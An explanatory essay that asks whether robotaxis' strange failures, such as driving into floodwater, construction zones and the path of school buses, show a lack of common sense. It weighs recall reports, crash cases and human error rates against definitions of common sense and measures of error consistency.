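# Strange failures of driverless cars as evidence of missing common sense

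## How driverless cars drive, and the argument drawn from their strange failures

A robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers. People in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and other American cities hail them with a phone app, and most trips are uneventful. Some go wrong in ways that look odd to anyone who drives. Robotaxis have driven into flooded roads, wet cement and fire scenes, and have blocked ambulances.

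In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred the largest operator, Waymo, from the state's freeways. The DMV had determined that Waymo's driverless operations there posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Seven weeks earlier Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had claimed that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles.

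The DMV acted because cars kept driving into construction zones, though Waymo reported no collision or injury from the latest of these incidents. A car that drives past the cones and through a work site without hitting anything isn't counted in a crash rate, but it raises doubt about whether the car has common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of how things, people and their purposes work, and the ability to apply it to new situations. Judging whether that doubt is justified requires a rough understanding of what happens inside the car.

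### One car at one junction

Suppose a robotaxi has to turn left at a junction in the evening. The light is green, but there is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic has priority. A van is coming the other way, and a woman with a pushchair stands at the kerb of the street the car will turn into. The car is driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits, without a human at the wheel. The ADS now has three jobs: perception, prediction and planning.

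Perception means finding what is around the car. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar does something similar with radio waves, but it also measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. Cameras detect colour, which the car needs to read traffic lights. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and carry no lidar. Many times a second, the software combines the readings into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and speed. Waymo also gives its software a detailed map, prepared in advance, that shows lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights, so the car doesn't have to work out the layout of a junction from scratch.

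The list of objects is an estimate. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that any system with external sensors has to build its model of the world from incomplete and noisy information. Some radar pulses return no echo, every sensor has a limited range, and one object can hide another. If a parked lorry hides the pushchair, the list will include a woman but no pushchair.

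In the prediction stage, the software forecasts how the things on the list will move. It usually gives each road user several possible futures, with a probability for each. For example, it might give the van an 85% chance of going straight on and a 15% chance of slowing to turn. (The figures here are invented, but their form is typical.) If the van is 50 metres away and doing 30 miles an hour, about 13 metres a second, it will arrive in just under four seconds. The software might give the woman a 60% chance of stepping off the kerb within the next three seconds.

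Planning is the choice of the car's own path. The software compares candidates, such as turning at once, creeping forward to wait in the middle, or staying behind the line, and gives each a score. In a simple version the score is a weighted sum:

cost = *a* × collision risk + *b* × rule-breaking + *c* × discomfort + *d* × delay

The software chooses the candidate with the lowest cost. The weights *a* to *d* determine how much of one bad outcome the car will accept to avoid another. The turn takes five seconds and the van will arrive in less than four, so turning at once scores very badly on collision risk, and the car creeps forward instead. The software repeats the process a fraction of a second later with new readings. By the time the van has passed, the woman has started to cross and the light has turned amber. Delay and the rule against blocking a junction now count in favour of moving,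 but the risk to the woman counts against it, and with sensible weights the car waits.

Engineers create most of this by training neural networks on recorded and simulated driving, rather than writing it by hand. They then test the networks on more such driving. Before Waymo took passengers onto freeways, it generated artificial scenarios and made many variants of each by changing the car's behaviour, the actions of other road users and the surrounding conditions, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Some newer designs combine much of perception, prediction and planning in one large network, so the jobs are less separate than they look at this junction.

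The division is still useful for diagnosis, because errors in one stage pass to the next. A planner that receives an incorrect list of objects will pick the best path for the wrong scene. To a bystander, this looks the same as a planner that received a correct list and chose badly.

### Limits, stops, helpers and recalls

No ADS drives everywhere. Each has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and times in which its makers intend it to drive. When Waymo received California's first permit for testing without a driver, the domain covered a handful of towns around Palo Alto, day or night, at up to 65 miles an hour, in nothing worse than fog and light rain (Stumpf 2018, *Waymo Issued California’s First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads*). The domain has grown a great deal since. In November 2025 the DMV approved an extension into further parts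 of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to a letter from Waymo (2026) to the state's utilities commission.

A human operator keeps older machines within such limits. A pilot, for example, may look at the weather and decide not to take off. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, observe that a driverless car has to enforce its own limits, and that it also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly pushes it outside them.

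That response is normally a fallback manoeuvre, a preset action such as pulling over. It is supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, when the ADS cannot or should not go on. Despite the name, the risk in that state is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. Koopman and Widen note that a robotaxi that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can obstruct an emergency crew, putting the people waiting for that crew at risk.

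A stopped car can get human help with its next step. Stumpf reports that in 2018 Waymo's cars already contacted support staff automatically when the software met a condition it could not interpret. In this work, called remote assistance, staff answer the car's queries or suggest a path from a distance, without steering it continuously. California required remote human monitors for driverless testing from the start. Mountain View Voice's *Waymo presses ahead on driverless testing* (2018) describes a permit under which two separate teams would watch the fleet. The permit did not disclose how many cars each monitor would follow at once, and the DMV's rules set no limit.

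When a fault lies in the driving software, the company usually issues a software recall. It files a safety defect notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and fixes the software, usually with an over-the-air update. Waymo has stressed that such a notice does not mean the cars leave the road, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

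The legal duty to notify applies even after the repair is done. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, though an update had fixed the fault in every affected car by December 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

A company may also file a recall notice before it has a final remedy. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. Waymo had no final remedy at the time, but it did have an interim remedy, a temporary measure that often limits where or when the cars drive. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes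 by 20 April. An interim remedy like this reduces the car's exposure to floods but need not change what the car does when it meets one.

### Driverless cars and supervised ones

Many private cars now steer, brake and change lanes by themselves while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. This is called driver assistance, and Tesla sells a well-known version as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Engineers grade automation in levels. At level two, the human must supervise all the time. At level three, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At level four, the system needs no human driver as long as it stays within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. Robotaxis in the strict sense are level four.

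California makes a similar distinction in its permits. According to a 2026 California State Assembly document, thirty-six companies have a permit to test with a driver and only six have a permit to test without one.

Mixing supervised cars with driverless ones makes the evidence unreliable. When a supervised car does something strange and crashes, a person has also failed to intervene. If the person does intervene, the strange act may go unrecorded. Tesla's reports on its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, show how much the two groups can differ. Data that NHTSA released in mid-November 2026 included eight Cybercab crashes. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that four involved cars with nobody in the driver's seat, all moving at less than five miles an hour. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one of them moving at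 53 miles an hour in Philadelphia.

### Who runs robotaxis

Waymo leads by a wide margin. The two recalls it filed in November 2026 covered its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company told CBS News that it serves over half a million trips a week on surface streets, where the freeway ban does not apply (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Its driverless service operates in fifteen metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and more than 1,000 of its cars are in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). The cars are ordinary production models to which Waymo adds its sensors and computers.

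Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicle, a pod with facing seats and no steering wheel. It has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas since opening to the public in 2025, and in November 2026 it began rides for employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Zoox could not charge for rides until July 2026, when it received a federal exemption that caps the vehicles at 2,500 a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026).

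Tesla's record is harder to assess. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that the service started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, so its early "robotaxi" record does not come from unsupervised cars. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service there on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars and Waymo had 1,321, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) by Teslarati, a site that follows Tesla closely. The site adds that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders, so Tesla's figure cannot be compared with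 Waymo's trip count.

Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, no longer operates. California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Chinese companies such as Baidu also run large fleets. The public record on American fleets is unusually full because federal rules require their operators to report crashes and defects.

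### The argument in five premises

The suspicion that these cars lack common sense often takes the form of a single video clip and a remark. Spelled out, it is an argument with five premises:

1. Driverless cars make errors that no competent human driver would make.
2. The best explanation of these errors is that the cars lack common sense.
3. Case-by-case fixes do not remove such errors.
4. Humans at a distance supply part of the judgement that the cars are missing.
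5. Low crash rates do not cancel this evidence.

The incidents that Koopman and Widen collect include a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete and others that dragged emergency tape and fallen power lines down a street. Koopman and Widen grant that human drivers make every type of mistake on their list. Some of those drivers are drunk, tired or distracted, so the first premise has to compare driverless cars with a sober, attentive and competent driver in the same circumstances. A non-human failure is an error that such a driver would almost never make.

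Inferring missing common sense from these errors is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would explain an observation better than its rivals. The inference is only as good as the comparison with those rivals. There are several here. For example, a car may enter a flooded street because its sensors missed the water, or because it detected the water but gave too much weight to keeping up with traffic.

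The premises about fixes and remote staff describe what we would expect if the cars lacked common sense. Each unusual road situation is very rare, but there are so many kinds that cars often meet one. If the cars lack some general ability, a fix for one situation should not carry over to similar ones, and similar errors should recur in slightly different settings. California's DMV described such a recurrence when it said that the November freeway incidents had followed corrective action for similar ones in May, CBS News reported. If the cars cannot make certain kinds of judgement, remote staff have to make them, so a fleet's record partly reflects the work of its staff.

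The last premise addresses the obvious reply that a fleet with so few injuries must understand the road well enough. A crash rate averages over everything the cars do and is compared with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Koopman objects, in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

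These strange failures may be evidence about what the cars understand or about how dangerous they are. Someone could accept that a robotaxi that drives into wet concrete doesn't understand what concrete is, and still prefer it to the average human driver.

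## What common sense is, and five ways to explain a strange driving error

Researchers have tried to give computers common sense since the early days of artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) said that a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. For example, a program told that a bridge is down should conclude on its own that cars cannot cross it.

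Later writers disagree about how much the term covers. Marcus and Davis, in *AI's hardest problem?*, treat common sense as knowledge that ordinary people share, such as that people don't like losing their money. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines it as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in reaching ordinary practical goals, so having the knowledge is not enough. A person could know many obvious facts and still behave foolishly. When we tell someone to use a little common sense, we want her to act on what she knows.

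Common sense can be defined narrowly, as a body of everyday knowledge, or broadly, as that knowledge plus the ability to apply it at the right moment. The line between the two is not always sharp, and Choi, a computer scientist, treats knowledge and reasoning as a continuum. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road may remember that children run after balls, or may work it out on the spot, and she probably couldn't say which.

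### The parts that matter on the road

A year later, in *Machines like Us*, a book on the same theme, Brachman and Levesque imagined a driverless car at a traffic light stuck on red. The car can follow lanes, avoid obstacles and calculate routes, but it cannot notice that a situation is abnormal, so it sits there indefinitely. Brachman and Levesque observe that much of human life is routine, such as an uneventful drive to work, and that people use common sense when something breaks the routine. Common sense supplies a quick, plausible explanation or a next step, and slower analysis can take over if that fails.

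Henry Kautz (2023), in his review of the book, also titled *Machines Like Us*, considers a driver waiting at the stuck light. After five minutes she may conclude that the signal is broken, turn round and cross at another junction. But if it is the Fourth of July and she can hear a marching band, a parade is the better explanation, and she needs a route that avoids the parade. A car that does not detect that five minutes is too long to wait will not look for either explanation.

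To find the explanation, the driver needs what researchers call naive physics and naive psychology. Naive physics is our everyday understanding of physical objects. A driver who sees a ladder coming loose on the roof of a van expects it to slide off the back, so she leaves a bigger gap. Naive psychology is our understanding of what people believe and want. A driver who sees a man with an armful of shopping behind an open car boot infers that he is probably loading it and is unlikely to step into the road.

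Drivers also assume that objects still exist when they can't see them. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, describes a car that turns right and briefly hides a cyclist. Software that works only from the current image loses track of the cyclist, while a person assumes by default that the cyclist is still there.

A collision on 8 May 2026 may have involved a failure of this kind. A police officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline. A human driver would understand that the officer was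 still there and that the order still applied. Neither account establishes whether the software dropped the officer from its list of objects, or kept him on it and treated his signal as expired.

### What common sense is not

Common sense is different from sharp perception. A short-sighted driver without her glasses may not see what is blocking the lane, but she can make out blurred brake lights and cars edging left, so she slows down. A driverless car's lidar, however, could measure every instrument in a marching band, and the software might still infer nothing about the street ahead.

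Common sense also differs from knowledge of traffic rules. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car that met a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco on 6 November 2026. In a traffic break, the highway patrol holds traffic behind its cars while a crew clears debris. The Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until officers drove into the gap. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he had no idea what a traffic break was when he first met one in California. He slowed down and stayed back anyway, because he reasoned that police officers swerving with their lights on probably didn't want him to pass them. Engineers could add a rule to the software that would help at the next traffic break, but perhaps not when the police do something else unfamiliar.

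Common sense is also different from general intelligence. Kautz notes that the book treats it as narrower than rationality, which can involve tasks of any complexity and any amount of reasoning. Finding the shortest route through forty delivery addresses is a hard problem that needs very little common sense. A van driver who can't solve it can still have the common sense not to park on a level crossing. Brachman concedes in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* that common sense "only takes you so far". The article's example is that underground stations still need signs telling people not to fetch things they have dropped on a live track.

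### Five cars and one flooded road

Brachman and Levesque claimed in 2021 that self-driving cars failed in ways that "make it clear they have no common sense". Their source was a magazine article about a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system. Even for a driverless car, the conclusion would be hasty, as the example of a flooded road shows.

Suppose half a metre of water, enough to stall or float a car, has collected in a dip on a road with a 45 mph limit. Five robotaxis arrive one after another, and each drives into the water.

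1. **Not sensed.** It is night, the water is black and still, and the laser pulses glance off it without returning. Nothing in the sensor readings reveals the water.
2. **Sensed but misclassified or lost.** The sensors pick up a shiny surface, and the software labels it wet tarmac.
3. **Recognised without its consequences.** The software correctly labels the surface as deep water, but has no representation of what deep water does to a car. It treats the lane as ordinary road.
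4. **Outweighed by another rule.** The software represents the danger, but a rule against stopping on a fast road wins.
5. **Caused by people outside the car.** The map wrongly marks the road as clear, or a remote assistant looking at a dim picture tells the car to go on.

All five cases would look the same on a bystander's video. A real robotaxi got into this sort of trouble during a storm in November 2026, when it sat disabled on a flooded stretch of road in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

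The third and fourth explanations differ in the penalties a planner adds up to compare paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping on this road adds 80 points because another car might hit the robotaxi from behind. Under the third explanation, the software has no representation of what water does, so entering the water adds nothing. Under the fourth, the danger is represented but outweighed. Entering might add 60 points, still less than 80, so the car goes in. On a street with a 25 mph limit, where stopping might add only 20 points, the car that represents the danger would stop, while the car with no such representation would drive in again.

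On the narrow definition, only the car that recognised the water without its consequences lacks common sense. A piece of everyday knowledge is missing.

On the broad definition, the car that followed the rule against stopping also lacks common sense. Levesque told TechTarget that it won't be enough for systems to know the right things and recite them when asked, because the principles must also guide behaviour. But a bad weight may be a single wrong number, and the car may behave sensibly once an engineer corrects it. The case that the car lacks common sense is stronger if the same software prioritises moving over avoiding obvious hazards in many unrelated situations.

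Under the narrow definition, the other three cars' errors don't show a lack of common sense. Under the broad one, it depends on what other evidence the cars had. If drivers ahead were turning round, or only the tops of the roadside posts were visible, a person with the same poor view would have suspected something was wrong. Likewise, we expect a driver whose satnav directs her into a lake to look at the road. Faulty sensors, labels or maps excuse a car's error only if the car detected no other sign of danger.

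### Telling the explanations apart

The best evidence is usually the car's own log, which can hold the sensor readings, the list of detected objects, the scores of the candidate paths and any messages from staff. Engineers can also replay the scene in simulation and change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the log would contain | Change that should make the car stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensed | No trace of the water in the readings | Daylight, or a sensor that can detect the water |
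| Misclassified or lost | Readings of the water, with a wrong label or none | The correct label, inserted by hand |
| Recognised without its consequences | The label "deep water", with no extra cost for entering | A high cost for entering deep water |
| Outweighed by another rule | A cost for entering, and a higher one for stopping | A lower speed limit |
| Caused by people outside the car | A wrong map entry or remote instruction | Removal of the entry or instruction |

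A successful re-test can mislead engineers. If they add a penalty for deep water and the car then stops, they have fixed how it handles water. They would have to try a collapsed lane or a deep spill of grain, without adding a penalty for each, to find out whether the car has any wider grasp of what a road surface must do. Logs also have limits, because companies generally keep them private and a design that does most of the driving in one large network may not produce a readable label or score. Engineers would then have to rely more on varied re-tests, which only require observing the car's behaviour.

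Recall reports are public, but some don't settle what caused the error. In the flood recall that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car had detected the water, which rules out a failure to sense it and makes misclassification unlikely. The report's space for the cause is blank, so an outsider can't tell whether the software lacked information about the consequences of deep water or gave them too little weight. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on the freeway recall, Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

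The school bus recall is more informative. Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on before the lights went off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature began causing this behaviour after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way, and the car moved off. This is a clear case of one rule outweighing another, although a change in prediction triggered it.

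We can check a diagnosis like this against later events. In November 2025 Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. If the wrong priority was the whole cause and the update worked, the violations should have stopped. A year later NHTSA was investigating whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had come after it. Either the repair was incomplete or the cars had another fault that produced the same behaviour.

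### What written rules can add

Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, tried to give a car some common sense by adding a layer of written rules to neural networks that processed images of simulated traffic from six cameras. The rules are defaults with exceptions. For example, drivers typically stop at a red light, but irresponsible ones don't always.

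Suppose the network detects no red light, but a group of cars is crossing the junction from the side. The rules imply that the light must be red, because so many drivers are unlikely to be breaking the law together. If several cars change lanes at the same spot and no nearby junction explains it, the rules imply that there is an obstacle, even if the network has not detected one.

In a rainy simulated town with 100 other vehicles, the network judged the light correctly 48% of the time alone and 85% of the time with the rules added. Across eight recordings, the gains ranged from about 5 to 56 percentage points. Some of the improvement reflects how poorly the network did alone. In two recordings it was right only about a quarter of the time, even though there were only two possible answers.

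With the rules, the system scored 100% in every recording of stopped vehicles blocking the road. But every frame contained an obstruction, so a program that always answered "blocked" would have scored 100% too.

A harder test used animals that were absent from the network's training data. The rules ran only when the network's measure of uncertainty was high, which is a crude way of detecting that something is abnormal. The network alone found none of the animals, while the combined system found 29% of them in one town and 33% in another, with no false alarms. All the tests ran in a simulator, and Kimbrell and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real roads.

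On the flooded road, such rules could help a car that had missed the water or mistaken it for wet tarmac, provided other cars were swerving round it. On an empty road at night, the car would have no other drivers' behaviour to reason from. The rules would also not help where a rule against stopping takes priority, because the method corrects what the car perceives and does not change how it ranks its rules.

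An advantage of written rules is that an engineer can read why the system reached its conclusion. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, may be another source of everyday knowledge, and Brachman and Levesque are cautiously excited by them, according to TechTarget. But Levesque complains that people understand so little about how these models arrive at particular answers.

Kautz's more general objection to default rules is that a programmer would need an astronomical number of them. Any odd observation has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and without probabilities the programmer must add a rule for every conflict between them. For example, cars may change lanes together because the road is flooded, the lane is about to end, or an ambulance is coming up behind. Each of these needs its own exception, and the ambulance calls for a different response from the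 flood.

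## Which errors would no human driver make?

Since human drivers make every type of mistake on Koopman and Widen's list, the argument's first premise can't mean that no human has ever made such errors. People who call an error non-human could mean any of these:

- People never make it.
- Only drunk, reckless or panicked people make it.
- People often make it, but for a different reason.
- People make it one at a time, while a whole fleet of cars repeats it identically.

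Whether a human driver would make an error depends partly on how we describe it. In one incident Koopman and Widen list, a robotaxi's software tracked the front half of an articulated bus and disregarded the back half, and the car drove into the back of the bus. Running into the back of a bus is an everyday accident, but perhaps no person has ever detected the back half of a bus and then disregarded it. Almost any error is unheard of if we describe it in enough detail. It is fairer to compare errors by what a bystander could see and to treat their causes separately. By that standard, very few robotaxi errors are ones that people never make.

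### Choosing the comparison driver

A robotaxi could plausibly be compared with the average driver, an attentive and competent driver, or a driver who would count as reasonable under the law.

The average for human drivers includes the driving people do while drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. This makes it a suitable baseline for comparing injury rates, because other road users are exposed to all of those drivers, but a poor one for judging common sense. A drunk man who drives through a barrier knows what barriers are for but is too drunk to use that knowledge, whereas intoxication can't explain the same error by a robotaxi.

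The legally reasonable driver has a different drawback as a standard, because the law sets out what drivers ought to do, and many competent people fall short of it every day. A breach of the law shows that a car is at fault, but human drivers may make the same mistake.

That leaves the attentive and competent driver. We have to settle who counts as competent before looking at the error, because if "competent" just means "doesn't make errors like this", the premise is true by definition and we learn nothing from it. A licensed driver who is sober, awake, watching the road and not in a panic should count, even if she then does something foolish.

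The choice can change the verdict on a single case. In October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reviews the investigation that Cruise commissioned, and the verdict on three moments in his timeline depends on the choice.

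While the woman was crossing its lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The Nissan was also accelerating towards the crossing, and many attentive drivers would probably have done the same. The robotaxi clearly fell short only of the legal standard, since California requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach someone on a crossing.

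After the Nissan hit the woman, she entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Braking immediately would have avoided the second collision. The investigators judged that a computer could have reacted in time but a reasonable human could not, so the collision was not a strange failure by human standards.

The robotaxi then stopped and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. The investigators conceded that an "alert and attentive human driver" would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking into it. No driver of that kind would make this error, but it is only rare among drivers in general, because some flee after a collision, as the driver of the Nissan did.

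Koopman complains that the investigators kept changing the standard they applied to the robotaxi, which can make almost any behaviour look acceptable. By his account, they treated it as a super-proficient machine when it accelerated, compared it with a reasonable human when it braked late, and treated it as an immature machine when it failed to recognise what it was driving over.

### How often people make the same mistakes

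The best American count of a comparable human error comes from an annual survey of school bus drivers. State directors of pupil transport ask the drivers to record every vehicle that illegally passes their stopped bus on a single day. According to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026), 101,334 drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia reported 56,024 such vehicles in 2026, or 0.55 per bus. That was the lowest rate since the survey began in 2011; the highest was 0.88, in 2012. About 26% of the country's school bus drivers took part, so the directors scaled the count up to roughly 213,800 illegal passings a day and 38.4 million in a 180-day school year.

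The survey did not count the drivers who stopped. If an average bus meets sixty drivers a day who have to stop for it, 0.55 passings a day would mean that just under 1% of them fail to. If it meets ten, the failure rate is 5.5%. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, has asked for this sort of denominator, including the number of legal stops, according to School Transportation News. He also warns that the counts have a margin of error because the bus drivers make them themselves.

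Drivers who illegally pass school buses don't seem to be a small group of reckless people. In Westchester County, New York, fewer than 5% of citations for passing a school bus involved repeat offenders, School Bus Fleet reports, although a fine may have taught some drivers to stop. Hout attributes part of the problem to what psychologists call "look but fail to see" errors, in which a driver looks at the bus without noticing it.

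Passing a stopped school bus is therefore a common human error, and it is the clearest example of one that driverless cars have made for a different reason. Waymo's cars had already stopped when a software priority made them move off. A human driver who has already stopped has plainly seen the bus, so "look but fail to see" doesn't explain why she then passes it, although impatience might. The published count does not separate people who stopped first from people who never slowed down.

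Flooded roads are a harder case because the official figures count deaths. The National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026) lists 66 of 230 deaths, or 29%, in the vehicle category. The share was 23% in *2024 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2025) and 37% in *2023 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2024). All three are well below the figure on the service's safety campaign page, *Turn Around Don't Drown*, which repeats a claim from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that over half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water.

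*Analysis of Flood Fatalities in the United States, 1959–2019* (2021) supports the older claim. It attributes 57.8% of deaths with known circumstances to incidents involving vehicles, but the circumstances were known for only 59% of all deaths. A few disasters can also swing the recent shares. Texas had 144 flood deaths in 2025, including 42 people who were camping. Outside Texas, 46 of the 86 deaths, or 53%, involved vehicles.

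The count of driving deaths in floods also depends on definitions. *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities*, in the Butler Eagle, a local newspaper, cites the weather service for 42 driving deaths out of 79 in 2023, but the official table lists 26 out of 70. Someone who climbs out of a stalled car and drowns could plausibly be counted under "vehicle" or "in water", which may explain part of the gap.

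Whatever the right share is, we can't use it to work out how often a competent driver enters floodwater. Some of the people who died never saw the water. About half of the American flood deaths with a recorded time happened at night, but most American flood deaths have no recorded time.

For their field study, *Motorist behaviour during the 2015 Shoalhaven floods*, Gissing, Haynes and colleagues watched a flooded back road in New South Wales, Australia, for nearly two hours one afternoon. A "road closed" barrier blocked one side of the road, and slow-moving water 10 to 30 centimetres deep covered about 50 metres of it. Of 154 motorists, 84% drove past the sign and through the water, including the driver of a school bus full of children, and emergency crews with no siren on and no visible emergency. A few people drove through, turned round, and drove back.

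It is unlikely that 84% of these people were drunk or panicking. It was daylight, and they could see both the sign and the water. Some waited until another car had gone first, which suggests they were thinking about the risk. The risk was not trivial, since Gissing and colleagues note that 30 centimetres of still water can float a small car. An Australian research centre, the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, surveyed 2,184 people and found that over half had driven or ridden through floodwater.

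Driving into shallow floodwater is thus a normal human error, or at least a normal gamble. The Australian count did not cover deep water on a fast road, where far fewer people might take the chance. It also covered only one road on one afternoon, and local drivers may have known that road well.

The evidence is weaker for work zones and stopped emergency vehicles. Koopman and Widen give no rates for human drivers in either case. They do describe at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles involving a driver-assistance system, with 15 injuries and one death. Because each of those cars was supposed to have a human supervisor, the crashes are poor evidence of how either unaided people or driverless cars behave.

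Crash statistics would not show whether human drivers make the same errors in work zones, since Waymo reported no collision in the latest freeway incidents. A fair comparison needs counts of the human drivers who pass the cones and leave unharmed, and of those who could have entered but turned away. Without both counts, calling these intrusions non-human rests on intuition. That intuition is reasonable for a sober driver at a clearly marked closure, but weaker at a badly marked one, where people make mistakes too.

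Hit-and-run drivers sometimes drag the people they have struck, as the Cruise car did, but they are typically fleeing, drunk, terrified or unaware that anyone is under the car. An attentive driver who has stopped after hitting someone and doesn't want to escape gets out or at least waits. Of the errors considered so far, the dragging is the strongest candidate for a non-human error, in the sense that only impaired, reckless or panicked people do it. That judgement is based on one case and on what the investigators thought a good driver would do, without a measured rate.

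### Comparing errors picture by picture

Two drivers rarely meet exactly the same scene, so road records can't easily show whether people and machines fail in the same situations. Vision researchers can avoid this problem by showing people and machines the same pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure called error consistency for this purpose.

The measure starts from how often two observers agree, meaning that both get a picture right or both get it wrong. Some agreement happens by chance. If the observers are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

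expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a test with black silhouettes of objects, people were right 75% of the time on average and the neural networks 54%. Two observers with those scores and unrelated errors would agree on 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 52% of the pictures. If they agreed on 64% instead, κ would be (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A κ of zero means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of one means both observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

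Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image-recognition networks of the time with data from people who had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of sixteen categories. People tended to get the same pictures wrong, much more often than chance would predict. The networks' errors hardly overlapped with people's on line drawings, or on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. But the networks agreed with one another even more than people did, despite their different designs.

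Those networks are old now. On *LAION-C* (2025), a harder test for models trained on huge collections of web images, κ between models and humans ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The paper calls the remaining differences "still quite large". To compare people and models at the same difficulty, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded distorted pictures by how much they lowered human accuracy. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with each other.

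Better models are not necessarily more humanlike, either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that identifying a silhouette correctly was distinct from giving the answer most people gave.

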